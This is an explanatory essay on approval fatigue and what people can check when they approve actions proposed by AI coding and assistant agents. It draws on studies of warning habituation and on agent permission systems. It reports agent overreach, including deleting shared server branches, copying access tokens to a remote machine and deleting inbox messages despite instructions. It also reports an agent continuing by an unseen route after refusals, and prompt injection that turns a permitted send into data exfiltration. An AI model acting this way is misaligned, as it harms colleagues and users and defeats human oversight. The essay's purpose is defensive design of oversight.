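# Approval fatigue and what people can verify when they approve automated actions

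## What an approval step does and what it can establish

An approval step is a point where software waits for a person to allow or refuse an action it has proposed. Banks use one when a customer confirms a transfer, and programming teams use one when a second engineer approves a change before it joins the main code. Approval steps have become far more frequent with agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions such as running commands, editing files and sending messages. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, says in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that a developer faces dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. People may check less as the requests repeat, which is usually called approval fatigue.

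Standing rules and automated reviewers can also keep an agent in check. A standing rule settles a whole class of actions in advance (always allow, always ask, never allow), and an automated reviewer, which is a model or a program, allows or blocks actions in the person's place. But of the controls that *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists, only approval at run time pauses the agent so that a person can decide. Its value therefore depends heavily on what that person can know when deciding.

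### The four stages

*Approval Laundering* (2026), a paper on how coding agents handle permission, describes an approval step in which the model proposes an action and the harness, the program that connects the model to its tools, displays it to a person. If the person approves, the harness executes the action. According to the paper, there is no further safeguard after approval.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident from the company's log of agent misbehaviour in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". In Git, a version-control program, a branch is a named line of work. Developers have branches on their own machines, and the team keeps a shared set on a server. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to select some of them, and issued a command to delete those that matched. The user may have meant only the branches on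 their own machine.

A command that fits this account would be:

`git ls-remote --heads origin 'feature/*' | cut -f2 | xargs git push origin --delete`

The part of the command before the first bar lists every branch on the server with a name like `feature/login`. The middle part keeps only their names, and the last part passes them to `git push`. According to Git's manual, `git push` usually sends work to the remote repository, but with the `--delete` option it removes branches instead. Nothing in the command refers to age; the agent decided earlier that the feature branches are the old ones.

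The approval view is everything the approver has on screen when deciding. In Claude Code's manual mode, according to Anthropic's documentation, it contains a short description, the exact command, the line "This command requires approval" and a list of possible answers. For the branches, the description might read "Delete old feature branches". The view would not show the branches' names, their owners, or whether they hold work that exists nowhere else.

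The user can then answer yes or no, and the prompt may also offer to stop asking about commands of the same form. If the user chooses that option for a shell command, Claude Code saves a standing rule in a settings file and applies it to later sessions in the same repository. If the user refuses and adds a comment, the agent receives the comment as the reason and keeps working. A refusal without a comment normally causes Claude Code to end the agent's turn.

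If the user approves, the harness runs the command and the server deletes every branch that matches the pattern at that moment, including a `feature/invoices` branch that a colleague created while the prompt was on the screen. Anthropic calls the deletion irreversible, which is slightly too strong, because anyone who has a local copy and notices the loss could push the branch back. Still, the default rules for Claude Code's automated reviewer, which the programmer Simon Willison has quoted on his blog, list deleting remote branches as destructive, along with rewriting the server's history.

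### Three questions behind one answer

An approval works as intended only if the approval prompt fully describes the proposed action, the user wants that action, and the system runs the same action the user approved. Users can directly judge only whether they want the action. They depend on the system for the other two conditions.

The branch prompt shows the full, exact command but omits the list of branches, which is what the user most needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) makes the same criticism of prompts that show commands rather than their effects on files: `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The branch prompt also omits the access that the agent will use. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) objects to the bare question "allow this action?" because the person cannot see what authority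 they are lending. In the branch example, the agent uses the user's own login, which may well carry the right to delete other people's work.

Sometimes a person can't judge an action without knowing what the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. Later, the agent asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The agent is allowed to use the tool, the recipient is correct, and the file name is unremarkable. The action is forbidden only because of what the agent copied into the file earlier, and a prompt limited to the pending step doesn't show that.

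An expert can check further by listing the branches in another window or trying the push with Git's `--dry-run` option, which reports what would happen without doing it. But the expert then has to gather the missing information by hand, and probably no one would do that for every prompt.

The user knows things the system doesn't about whether a proposed action is wanted. The server checks only whether the login has the right to delete branches, which it does. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of permission decisions among software practitioners, likewise notes that an agent can stay within its permissions and still exceed the scope of its task. Telling the agent to be careful is not enough to prevent this. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting" and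 it began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway. No mechanism enforced her instruction. The approval step therefore gives the user a chance to stop unwanted actions that the server would allow, although in one large test that Anthropic commissioned, approvers missed most of the dangerous commands.

Every approval step assumes that the action approved is the action executed, which *Approval Laundering* states as an equation. The paper is about harnesses that silently run something broader or later than what the person confirmed. The remedy is a binding, a technical guarantee that an approval permits only the action under review, but approvers cannot tell from the prompt whether one exists. They also cannot tell whether a refusal will stop the action. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that collecting an approval or refusal does not by itself make the system follow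 it.

"The same action" can mean the same command or the same effect. In the branch example, the text of the command does not change between approval and execution, but the set of branches it deletes can grow. Git has an option that makes a push fail unless the branch on the server still points to the commit the user expects, but the agent's command does not use it.

An approval shows only that the user wants what the view describes. To show that the user wanted what happened, the view must also match the proposed action, and the proposed action must match what was executed. The software has to ensure both. A careful person shown an incomplete view will approve bad actions in good conscience, and it would be a mistake to attribute those approvals to fatigue.

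### What approvers know in different settings

The person approving an agent's permission prompt usually wrote the request a few minutes earlier and knows what they meant by it. They tend not to know the technical details, such as what a chain of commands does or what state the server is in. Fewer people now see these prompts in Claude Code because Anthropic made an automated reviewer the default for new sessions on several of its plans in August 2026. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

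A pull request, which is a proposal to merge changes into shared code, nearly reverses this. The reviewer reads it as a diff, a display of the lines that the change adds and removes. Reviewers often know the code well but know little about the original request. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* states that where a repository requires approvals, the approval of the person who asked the Copilot agent for a change does not count, so someone else must approve it. This gives the team an independent check, but from a reviewer who knows less about what the requester wanted.

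An approval can also go stale if the code changes after the reviewer gives it. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* warns that a developer can get a pull request approved and then push different code, unless the repository cancels approvals when new changes arrive. The same cancellation applies to Copilot's approvals. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (September 2026) announced that these count towards the required number if a repository enables them.

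Infrastructure plans show the approver much more than the branch prompt does. Terraform, a HashiCorp tool, creates and alters servers and other resources from a written specification. Before it acts, it can produce a plan, which HashiCorp says changes nothing and lets people check the proposed changes against what they expected. The plan lists each resource that Terraform will create, change or destroy, with totals at the end. It can still omit details. In HashiCorp's sample, the identifier of a new resource appears only as "(known after apply)" because it does not exist yet.

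If the engineer saves the plan to a file and passes that file to `terraform apply`, Terraform performs the saved operations without another approval prompt, according to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*. Without the file, `terraform apply` makes a new plan and by default prompts for approval of that one. An engineer who studies a plan in the morning and runs the command without the file in the afternoon is therefore approving a different plan, which may differ in content from the first.

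Payments are the clearest case because payers generally know whom they mean to pay and how much, so the decision depends on two facts that fit on a small screen. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) summarises the European rules, which require the approval code for a remote payment to be specific to the amount and the payee. The payer must see both, and a change to either makes the code invalid. These rules do not help a payer who is mistaken about the payee, for instance because of a forged invoice.

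Decisions about people are probably the hardest to check. An official may have to confirm a program's recommendation to refuse a benefit, or a recruiter may have to confirm its ranking of job applicants. The decision affects someone other than the approver, and only that person may know the facts that would expose an error, such as a misread medical record. The approver also has to judge whether the decision is right about the claimant, not whether it is what the user wants, because an agency's wish to refuse a claim doesn't justify refusing it.

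### Where bad proposals come from

Overreach is an action that goes beyond what the user asked for. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, use "overeagerness" for much the same thing: surprising, sometimes reckless actions that pursue the user's goal but go beyond what a reasonable user would expect. In one of their examples, from OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart a stalled job that the user had only asked it to keep alive. Yan also counts reading as overreach when an agent opens financial data or personal messages outside the assigned task. Overreach is hard to spot because, as Anthropic observes, it looks like reasonable problem-solving carried past what the user authorised.

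In an honest mistake, the agent gets a fact wrong, such as mistaking a shared resource for a test copy or a colleague's branch for its own. In a prompt injection, someone has planted instructions in material the agent reads (a web page, a file, or a tool's output) that divert it from the user's task. The fourth entry on Anthropic's list is a model with a goal of its own, which the company wrote it was not seeing in practice at the time.

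Any of these could produce the branch command, and each time the prompt would look the same and the right answer would be no. But the approver would need different knowledge to reach that answer in each case. If the user meant only the branches on their own machine, the approver only needs to remember that and recognise that the command acts on the server. If the agent has mistaken live branches for dead ones, the approver needs facts about the server that the view omits. If the agent got the instruction to delete the branches from a comment in some file, the approver needs to know that, and a description in the agent's own words may not reveal it.

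### Counting right and wrong decisions

Judging whether an approval step works takes four rates. The counts below are invented, for one approver who answers 1,000 requests.

| | Bad requests | Good requests | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 3 | 27 | 30 |
| Allowed | 17 | 953 | 970 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of requests that are bad, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The detection rate is the share of bad requests that the approver refuses, here 3 of 20, or 15%. The false refusal rate is the share of good requests that the approver refuses, here 27 of 980, or about 2.8%. The approval rate is the share of all requests that the approver allows, here 970 of 1,000, or 97%.

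The approval rate is the easiest of these to collect and the least informative. Imagine a second approver who refuses all 20 bad requests and 10 good ones. That person also allows 970 of 1,000, so the approval rate is again 97%, with a detection rate of 100% instead of 15%. The algebra shows why. With prevalence *p*, detection rate *d* and false refusal rate *f*,

approval rate = 1 − [*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*]

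When *p* is 2%, raising *d* from zero to one changes the approval rate by two percentage points. Nearly all the rest of the rate depends on how people treat good requests. A high approval rate can therefore result from careless approval or from excellent review of mostly harmless requests.

The detection rate can mislead on its own, because an approver who refuses everything scores 100%. Hossain and colleagues therefore pair the share of unsafe requests that people approve (one minus the detection rate) with the share of legitimate requests they approve (one minus the false refusal rate). Anthropic similarly pairs its automated reviewer's false-negative rate (the share of dangerous actions that get through) with its false-positive rate (the share of benign actions it blocks).

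An ordinary log of prompts and answers shows only how often the approver says yes. It doesn't show how many requests were bad or how many of those the approver refused, because requests aren't labeled as good or bad. Someone can find both numbers by classifying past requests by hand. Another way to measure how well the approver catches bad requests is a seeded test, which inserts harmless imitations of them and counts how many the approver refuses.

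## Why people approve dangerous actions, and how much of it is fatigue

The usual explanation for careless approval is approval fatigue, which Anthropic cited in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. An experiment the company published in August 2026 supports this explanation only in part, because most testers approved a dangerous command even early in a session.

### The test of 1,053 approvers

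Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

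Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the dangerous command, a detection rate of 13.6% with a sampling error of about two percentage points either way. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked most of the same commands.

Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published the study to support replacing permission prompts with the automated reviewer. Before the study came out, Willison reports, Anthropic's Cat Wu told a conference audience that, for the main risks, the danger was already "far lower than the average human reviewer". The numbers may still be right, but outsiders can't easily check them. Anthropic's article includes no examples of the commands and doesn't say how many testers the 17% and 5% figures are based on.

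The test environment could have biased the result in either direction. People tend to take more care when they know they are being evaluated, but these testers had no code or data of their own to lose. Having nothing to lose probably matters more, so developers working on their own projects would probably do somewhat better than 13.6%.

The fall from 17% to 5% is the weaker finding. Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may differ from the rest. People who read every command get through fewer of them, so those who click through quickly may be over-represented in the late group. That group was also fairly small. Unless the detection rate rose mid-session, an overall rate of 13.6% means no more than about three in ten testers faced the command that late. The 5% would then be based on about 15 refusals.

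### How much fatigue can explain

If every tester had been as alert as those who met the dangerous command early, who detected it 17% of the time, testers would have refused about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143. They would still have approved about 874, or 96% of the 910 they did approve. On these figures, fatigue that built up during the session accounts for roughly 36 of the 910 bad approvals.

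Fatigue matters much more late in a long session, when the share of dangerous commands people reject has fallen from 17% to 5%, a drop of about 70%. But if a design prevented that drop and changed nothing else, people would still approve about five in six dangerous commands.

The testers had been dismissing dialog boxes for years, and some had presumably answered many agent prompts before the study began, so the 17% is not the rate for someone new to such prompts. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) splits the effect of a decision aid at a given time into an immediate effect and a habituation effect, which is the part that repeated exposure adds. Anthropic's comparison covers only exposure within one session. To measure the whole habituation effect, researchers would have to assign earlier exposure at random and include people who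 had never used an agent.

Yan's experiment is also evidence that fatigue is not the whole explanation. Yan asked participants to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, which took about 15 minutes, and to answer carefully. According to the summary in *Let the Agent Do It?*, the 113 participants had explicitly approved most of the overreach at run time. Fifteen minutes is too short for people to get very tired. The actions concerned an inbox, a calendar and a trip, so the participants probably also understood the wording of what they approved.

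### Habituation to repeated warnings

Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated stimulus. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains it as a comparison. The first exposure to a warning leaves a mental model, and the brain automatically and unconsciously compares each later warning with that model. If the two seem alike, the brain relies on the model and gives the new warning less attention. On this account, someone who has seen two hundred permission prompts is largely responding to a memory of them.

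The same researchers ran the best behavioural test. They built an app store and asked students to download and rank three apps each weekday for three weeks. Before each download, the store showed a warning that listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers named four permissions the students must never accept, such as charging purchases to a credit card, and made them pass a quiz on the list. They also warned the students that they might lose their course credit if they reviewed too many risky apps. About a third of the 7,248 warnings included a forbidden permission.

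At the start, students refused 87% of the risky apps. By the end, those who always saw the same style of warning refused 55%. In the fitted model, each further warning cut the odds of a refusal by about 2.7%. Over the 71 or so warnings that the average student saw, this compounds to a drop in the refusal rate from 89% to about 54%.

This could have a cause other than habituation. The students may have learned that the warnings didn't matter, because the risky apps they installed did them no harm. But the apps also did no harm to a second group, who saw warnings whose colours, symbols and animations kept changing, and that group's refusal rate fell only to 76%. The 21-point gap between the groups must therefore come mostly from the look of the warnings, as we would expect from habituation. The remaining 11 points of the fall could have either cause.

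*Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) used a design closer to Anthropic's. Online workers dismissed the same dialog repeatedly, and when its text changed, only 14% noticed immediately. Everyone had seen many repetitions, so the researchers could not tell how much the repetition was to blame. A follow-up, *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), added groups who had seen few repetitions and found that heavy repetition cut the share who responded to the change by a factor of three, about the same ratio as Anthropic's 17% to 5%. When the dialog forced people to interact with the changed text, extra repetition made no difference, which suggests that habituated people can still understand the text if something draws their attention to it.

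Part of this is sensible behaviour. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review, describes a study in which the time people spent on a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. Nobody needs 15 seconds to reread a message they already know, but reading this quickly becomes a problem when a fourth message looks like the first three and its content is different.

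Brain imaging supports the mechanism, although it can't show how many bad requests people approve. In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) scanned 22 people while showing them 20 security warnings and 20 ordinary program screens, six times each in random order. Activity in visual and attention-related areas fell steadily over the six viewings, and in most areas it fell at a similar rate for warnings and ordinary screens. Activity rose in regions that researchers associate with mind wandering. The participants made no security decisions and only pressed a key to report whether each image was common in their experience.

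Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments, two of them in the field, which indicate that people who habituate to everyday notifications also respond less to security warnings that resemble them, even when they can consciously tell the two apart. If that carries over to agents, developers can be habituated to permission prompts before they see the first one of the day. Some of the apparent early carelessness in Anthropic's study may be habituation that the testers already had when they joined it.

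Sleep seems to help a little. Vance and colleagues found that students were more likely to refuse a risky app after a break of a day or more, though the statistical evidence is thin. In their scanner experiment, the overnight recovery did not make up for the decline over the week.

Evidence from agent users is suggestive but weaker. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 33.6% of respondents reported becoming less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after noticing that the requests were all alike. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from coding agents. Their average approval rate rose from 30.5% in the first half of their reviews to 36.6% in the second. The rise could reflect rubber-stamping, but the agents may also have improved over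 those seven months, or the reviewers may have learned which tasks to give them. Their written comments did not become shorter or less specific.

### Missing what is rare

People also miss bad cases because such cases are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to find a tool among other objects in cluttered pictures, a laboratory version of screening baggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

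The searchers gave up sooner when they thought they were unlikely to find anything. Later work on the effect suggests that people also demand more evidence before they report a rare target, which is partly reasonable. Suppose an approver notices something odd about a request, and this oddity is ten times as common among bad requests as among good ones. If a third of all requests are bad, as in the app store, the chance that this one is bad is 83%. If 2% are bad, the chance is only 17%, and an approver who allows the request will usually be right.

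Whether the approver should wave it through depends on the stakes. If a bad approval costs *H* and a needless refusal costs *C*, refusing is the better choice whenever the chance that the request is bad exceeds

*C* / (*C* + *H*)

When the harm, *H*, would be a hundred times as bad as a needless refusal, the threshold for refusing is about 1%, so a 17% suspicion is well above it. Approvers who allow anything that is "probably fine" are using a threshold of 50%. Testers have little reason to use a lower one in a test environment, where *H* is close to zero for them.

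Agent approval resembles the condition in this experiment where tools were rare. For a tester who had answered 50 harmless prompts before the dangerous one, about 2% of the prompts were dangerous. But rarity alone does not explain the result, because Wolfe's searchers still found 70% of the rare tools, while Anthropic's testers refused at most 17% of dangerous commands.

### Declining vigilance

Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for an infrequent signal. The classic experiment, reported in Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), grew out of wartime concern about radar operators. For two hours, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial, one step every second. They had to press a key whenever it jumped two steps, which happened a dozen times each half-hour. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and about a quarter in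 the second, and then their performance roughly levelled off.

Vigilance declines with time on a task, whatever the signal looks like, whereas habituation is specific to a particular stimulus and weakens when that stimulus changes. Both get worse during a long session of approvals, so they are easy to confuse, and Anthropic's result by prompt count cannot separate them. Kirwan and colleagues included 20 screens that appeared only once to check that general tiredness was not causing the decline.

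The resemblance to approval prompts is fairly loose. Mackworth's signal lasted only a moment, so anyone whose attention lapsed then missed it, whereas a permission prompt stays on the screen until someone answers it. Vigilance research probably applies better to a developer who lets an agent run and watches its output scroll past, ready to interrupt. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 69.2% of respondents reported interrupting, redirecting or stopping agents in this way.

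### Trust in a machine that is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave students a simulated flying task. Some had a computer that monitored the gauges and prompted them when something needed a response, and the others watched the gauges unaided. Students with the computer responded to 59% of the events it failed to flag, while students without it responded to 97% of the same events. Students with the computer also followed wrong recommendations from it, even when other instruments they knew to be reliable showed otherwise.

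An agent's prompt works a little like such a recommendation. The agent chose the command because it seemed useful for the task, and often describes it in its own words. The approver usually has less to go on than the students did, because there is no second gauge to check the prompt against. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research on experienced developers who assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. People keep using these shortcuts because they work most of the time.

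Trust and habituation can both lead people to approve a dangerous action, but they call for different remedies. A redesigned prompt might regain the attention of someone who has stopped noticing it, but it would do little for someone who reads the command and concludes that the agent must have a reason. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 31.8% of respondents reported watching an agent less closely once it had performed reliably several times. This trust is often reasonable, but past performance is a poor guide when the agent reads a planted instruction or misjudges what a shared server is for.

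### Not understanding the command

An approver who reads every word can still approve a dangerous command without knowing what it does. Most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, so the approver has to work out its effects. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* identifies this as the least informative common format.

The best evidence on whether people understand what they approve comes from phone permissions. *Android Permissions* (Felt et al., 2012) found that 17% of people paid attention to the permissions when installing an app. Asked what three permissions meant, only 3% of survey respondents got all three right. Android permissions were short phrases in ordinary language. A chain of shell commands is harder to understand, although the people asked to approve one are usually programmers.

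People may also overrate their understanding. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 73% said they fully understood how their agents behaved. In interviews for the same study, almost half of the 18 participants described their understanding as partial or absent. The two groups answered in different formats, so the difference is only weak evidence that approvers are overconfident.

Detection rates from the other experiments suggest that recognising the danger is a large part of the problem.

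| Setting | Did people know what to look for? | Share of bad cases | Caught in the easier condition | Caught in the harder condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent prompts (Anthropic) | No | One per session | About 17% (early) | About 5% (after 50 prompts) |
| App permissions (Vance and colleagues) | Yes, from a list of four | About a third | 87% (at the start) | 55% (after three weeks) |
| Tools in pictures (Wolfe and colleagues) | Yes | 50% or 1% | 93% (common) | 70% (rare) |
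| Pointer on a dial (Mackworth) | Yes | Under 1% | About 85% (first half-hour) | About 75% (second half-hour) |

The experiments differ too much for exact comparison, but people who knew exactly what a bad case looked like caught more than half of them, even after weeks of repetition or when bad cases were very rare. Anthropic's testers had no list of bad cases and had not been told that catching dangerous commands was part of the job, so they had to recognise the danger from the command itself.

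Anthropic's study can't show how many of the 910 testers misjudged the command after reading it and how many never read it. The researchers could easily have separated the two groups by showing each tester the same command again at the end and asking whether it was safe to run. Testers who then called it dangerous had probably not read it the first time, and those who still called it safe had not understood it.

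### Pressure to finish

The person approving an agent's action is usually also the person who wants the task done. Approving takes one keystroke and lets the work continue, while refusing means explaining or doing the job another way. A developer in *Let the Agent Do It?* complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. Another said of working to a deadline, "I need to deliver this in 3 hours [...] I'm not going to read anything." Anthropic's paid testers may have felt similar pressure, since they had tasks to complete.

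These are self-reports from people who volunteered to talk about permissions. Hospitals have better records. Prescribing software interrupts doctors with alerts about allergies, doses and drug interactions. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed studies in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. Many of those overrides were correct, because alerts often appear when the doctor already knows about the interaction and has allowed for it.

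*Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (Ancker et al., 2017) tested why clinicians ignore alerts, using three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians. The likelihood that a clinician accepted a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same patient visit. It also fell as the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient rose. But clinicians with more patients were no less likely to accept alerts, and acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over the months.

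In that clinic system, the number of alerts people faced at once mattered, as did the share that contained no new information, but total workload and months of exposure did not. Tiredness alone doesn't easily explain this pattern. If agent approval works the same way, removing pointless prompts would help more than giving people breaks.

Medical alerts resemble agent prompts in that they are frequent, mostly unhelpful and interrupt other work, but the comparison has limits. A doctor who overrides an alert is keeping their own decision despite a software warning, while a developer who approves a command is accepting a decision the software made. An alert also describes the danger, which a permission prompt often doesn't, so a doctor can ignore the alert and still know the risk.

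### When repetition itself wins approval

Some login systems send a request to the account owner's phone and allow the login when the owner taps "approve". An attacker who has stolen the password can trigger that request repeatedly until the owner gives in. Uber reported in 2022 that an intruder got into a contractor's account this way. The contractor did not approve the early requests but eventually accepted one.

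The arithmetic favours whoever keeps asking. If a person has a chance *q* of accepting any one request, the chance of accepting at least one of *n* is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

A person who would approve only 1% of login requests they didn't make has about a 40% chance of approving at least one of 50. This estimate treats the requests as independent, which probably understates the risk, because by the thirtieth request in the middle of the night, many people will assume that their phone is malfunctioning and that tapping "approve" will make it stop. Many systems now require the account owner to type a number shown on the login screen, which the owner can't see if someone else is logging in.

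Agents can put a person in a similar position without anyone intending it. A refused agent often looks for another way to do the same thing, and may then ask permission for that. One developer in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several of an agent's requests while debugging. The agent then stopped asking and continued by a route the developer could not identify. When an agent does keep asking, even a fully alert user is at a disadvantage, because approving any one version of an unwanted action lets it through.

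The volume of prompts also drives people to switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the user had approved a prompt that showed a command but not its effects. People who post such reports are not a random sample of users, but Anthropic also reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. A detection rate measured on people who answer prompts leaves out users who bypass them.

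## Choosing which actions a person should approve

Approvers miss most bad requests even at the start of a session, and long runs of prompts seem to make them worse. Whoever designs an approval step therefore has to choose which requests are worth a person's attention. Leaving aside the cost of refusing good requests, a prompt pays for itself only if

*p* × *d* × *H* > *c*

where *p*, *d* and *H* again stand for prevalence, detection rate and the harm of a bad approval, and *c* is the cost of answering. Suppose one request in a thousand is bad, the approver refuses 15% of the bad ones, and each answer takes ten seconds. The prompt then breaks even only if a bad action would cost about 18 hours of work. An edit that the user can reverse in a minute is nowhere near that, while the loss of a production database is far above it. The formula is also generous to prompts, because it treats *d* as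 fixed, when each extra prompt probably lowers it a little for all the others.

### A procedure for sorting actions

Agent makers already let many actions run without a person's approval. In Claude Code's auto mode, an automated reviewer replaces most approval prompts. Anthropic lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder without any review, on the grounds that version control records the edits. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, does most of its work in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval.

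A designer can extend this approach by judging each kind of action on its reversibility, its reach, and whether the user asked for it. An action is reversible only if somebody would notice the damage in time and could restore what was there. Its reach is the set of people and systems it can affect, from the project folder to colleagues, customers or the public. The user may have named the action and its target, made a vague request that the agent interpreted, or asked for nothing like it.

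There are five treatments, from cheapest to most expensive, and the designer picks the first one that fits:

1. Run the action freely if it only reads ordinary project files.
2. Run it in isolation if it can do its job without secrets or access to anyone else's systems.
3. Run it with undo if it has to change the user's real files but the system can save a copy first.
4. Send it to an automated reviewer if a general policy and the user's own words settle the answer, and the organisation could live with an occasional mistake.
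5. Ask a person about everything else.

Nobody has tested this procedure as a whole, although there is evidence on most of its parts. For ten typical agent actions, it gives these results:

| Action | Can it be undone? | Whom or what can it affect? | Did the user ask for it? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and read source files | Nothing to undo | The project | Implied by the task | Run freely |
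| Run the build and the tests | Depends on the code they call | Unknown beforehand | Implied by the task | Isolation |
| Install a package the agent chose | Yes, inside a container | Anything the package's code can reach | No | Isolation |
| Edit a source file | Yes, from a saved copy | The project | Yes | Undo |
| Discard uncommitted work with `git reset --hard` | Only from a copy made beforehand | The user's own work | Sometimes | Undo |
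| Push code to the task's own branch | Partly, since others may have copied it | The team | Usually | Automated review |
| Post a script on a public site to get help | No | Anyone | No | Automated review, which should refuse |
| Delete "old" branches on the server | Only if someone kept a copy | Colleagues | Unclear | A person |
| Email a client | No | An outsider | Yes, but not the wording | A person |
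| Alter the production database | Partly, from a backup | Customers | Yes | A person |

The build should run in isolation because nobody can judge it from the command alone. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which normally deletes old build files and compiles the program again. A file in the project determines what "clean" deletes, and in one of the paper's two example projects it also deletes the source code and its history. The paper's system, Caper, takes a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the command there with the network off, and gives a language model a short report of what changed. Caper keeps the result if the model allows the command; otherwise it restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason. The sandbox adds about half a second to each allowed command.

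The container also protects against a bad package, but only as long as it holds nothing worth stealing and can't send data out. Willison describes a malicious package whose instructions tell the agent to run a program before the tests, supposedly to fetch "model files", when the program actually steals data. He isn't sure how any version of auto mode could stop that, and would rather run agents where they can't reach anything harmful.

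Undo has a similar weakness, because nobody can recall data that has left the machine. It also requires a program or a person to compare the saved copy with the result and notice the damage. Wu and colleagues tested YoloFS, which shows the agent a summary of its file changes after each command so that it can reverse them. In 102 tasks where a tool secretly damaged a file, the agent reversed something in 66. Of the other 36 runs, 33 ended in harm.

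The automated reviewer's decision depends most on whether the user asked for the action. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a reviewer that can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has authorised them clearly enough. Anthropic describes a case of unclear authorisation, in which a user said "cancel my job" and the agent searched a shared cluster and tried to delete the job with the closest name. If the user had given the job's number, a reviewer could have checked it against the job the agent had chosen, but without the number only the user knew which job they meant.

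Designers can often make an action safer instead of asking a person to approve it. If the harness fetched a copy of every branch before deleting any, the branch clean-up would become largely reversible and an automated reviewer could probably handle it. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, with the option to undo afterwards. Some actions need no case-by-case decision. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts that Anthropic published, reports that engineers at the self-driving company Nuro use their settings to block recursive deletes outright. These commands remove a folder and everything in it.

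### Letting users write the rules

In August 2026, Yan's experiment with the simulated day tested whether users are the best people to decide in advance which actions need their approval. The 113 participants were US residents who did not work in software. The day's tasks required 11 of the 18 actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach: calling the airport, adding $12 travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass, announcing the trip publicly, permanently deleting an old work timesheet, reading the user's bank transactions and reading their private messages.

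One group of 34 people had to allow or refuse every action. For a second group of 44, a language model had sorted the actions beforehand. It let eight run and sent ten to each participant, including all seven that were overreach. Before the day began, the remaining 35 people set standing rules for whether the assistant should go ahead, ask or never act when an action would spend money, send or publish something, delete something, or look at private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

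| | Approve everything | Automated sorting | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

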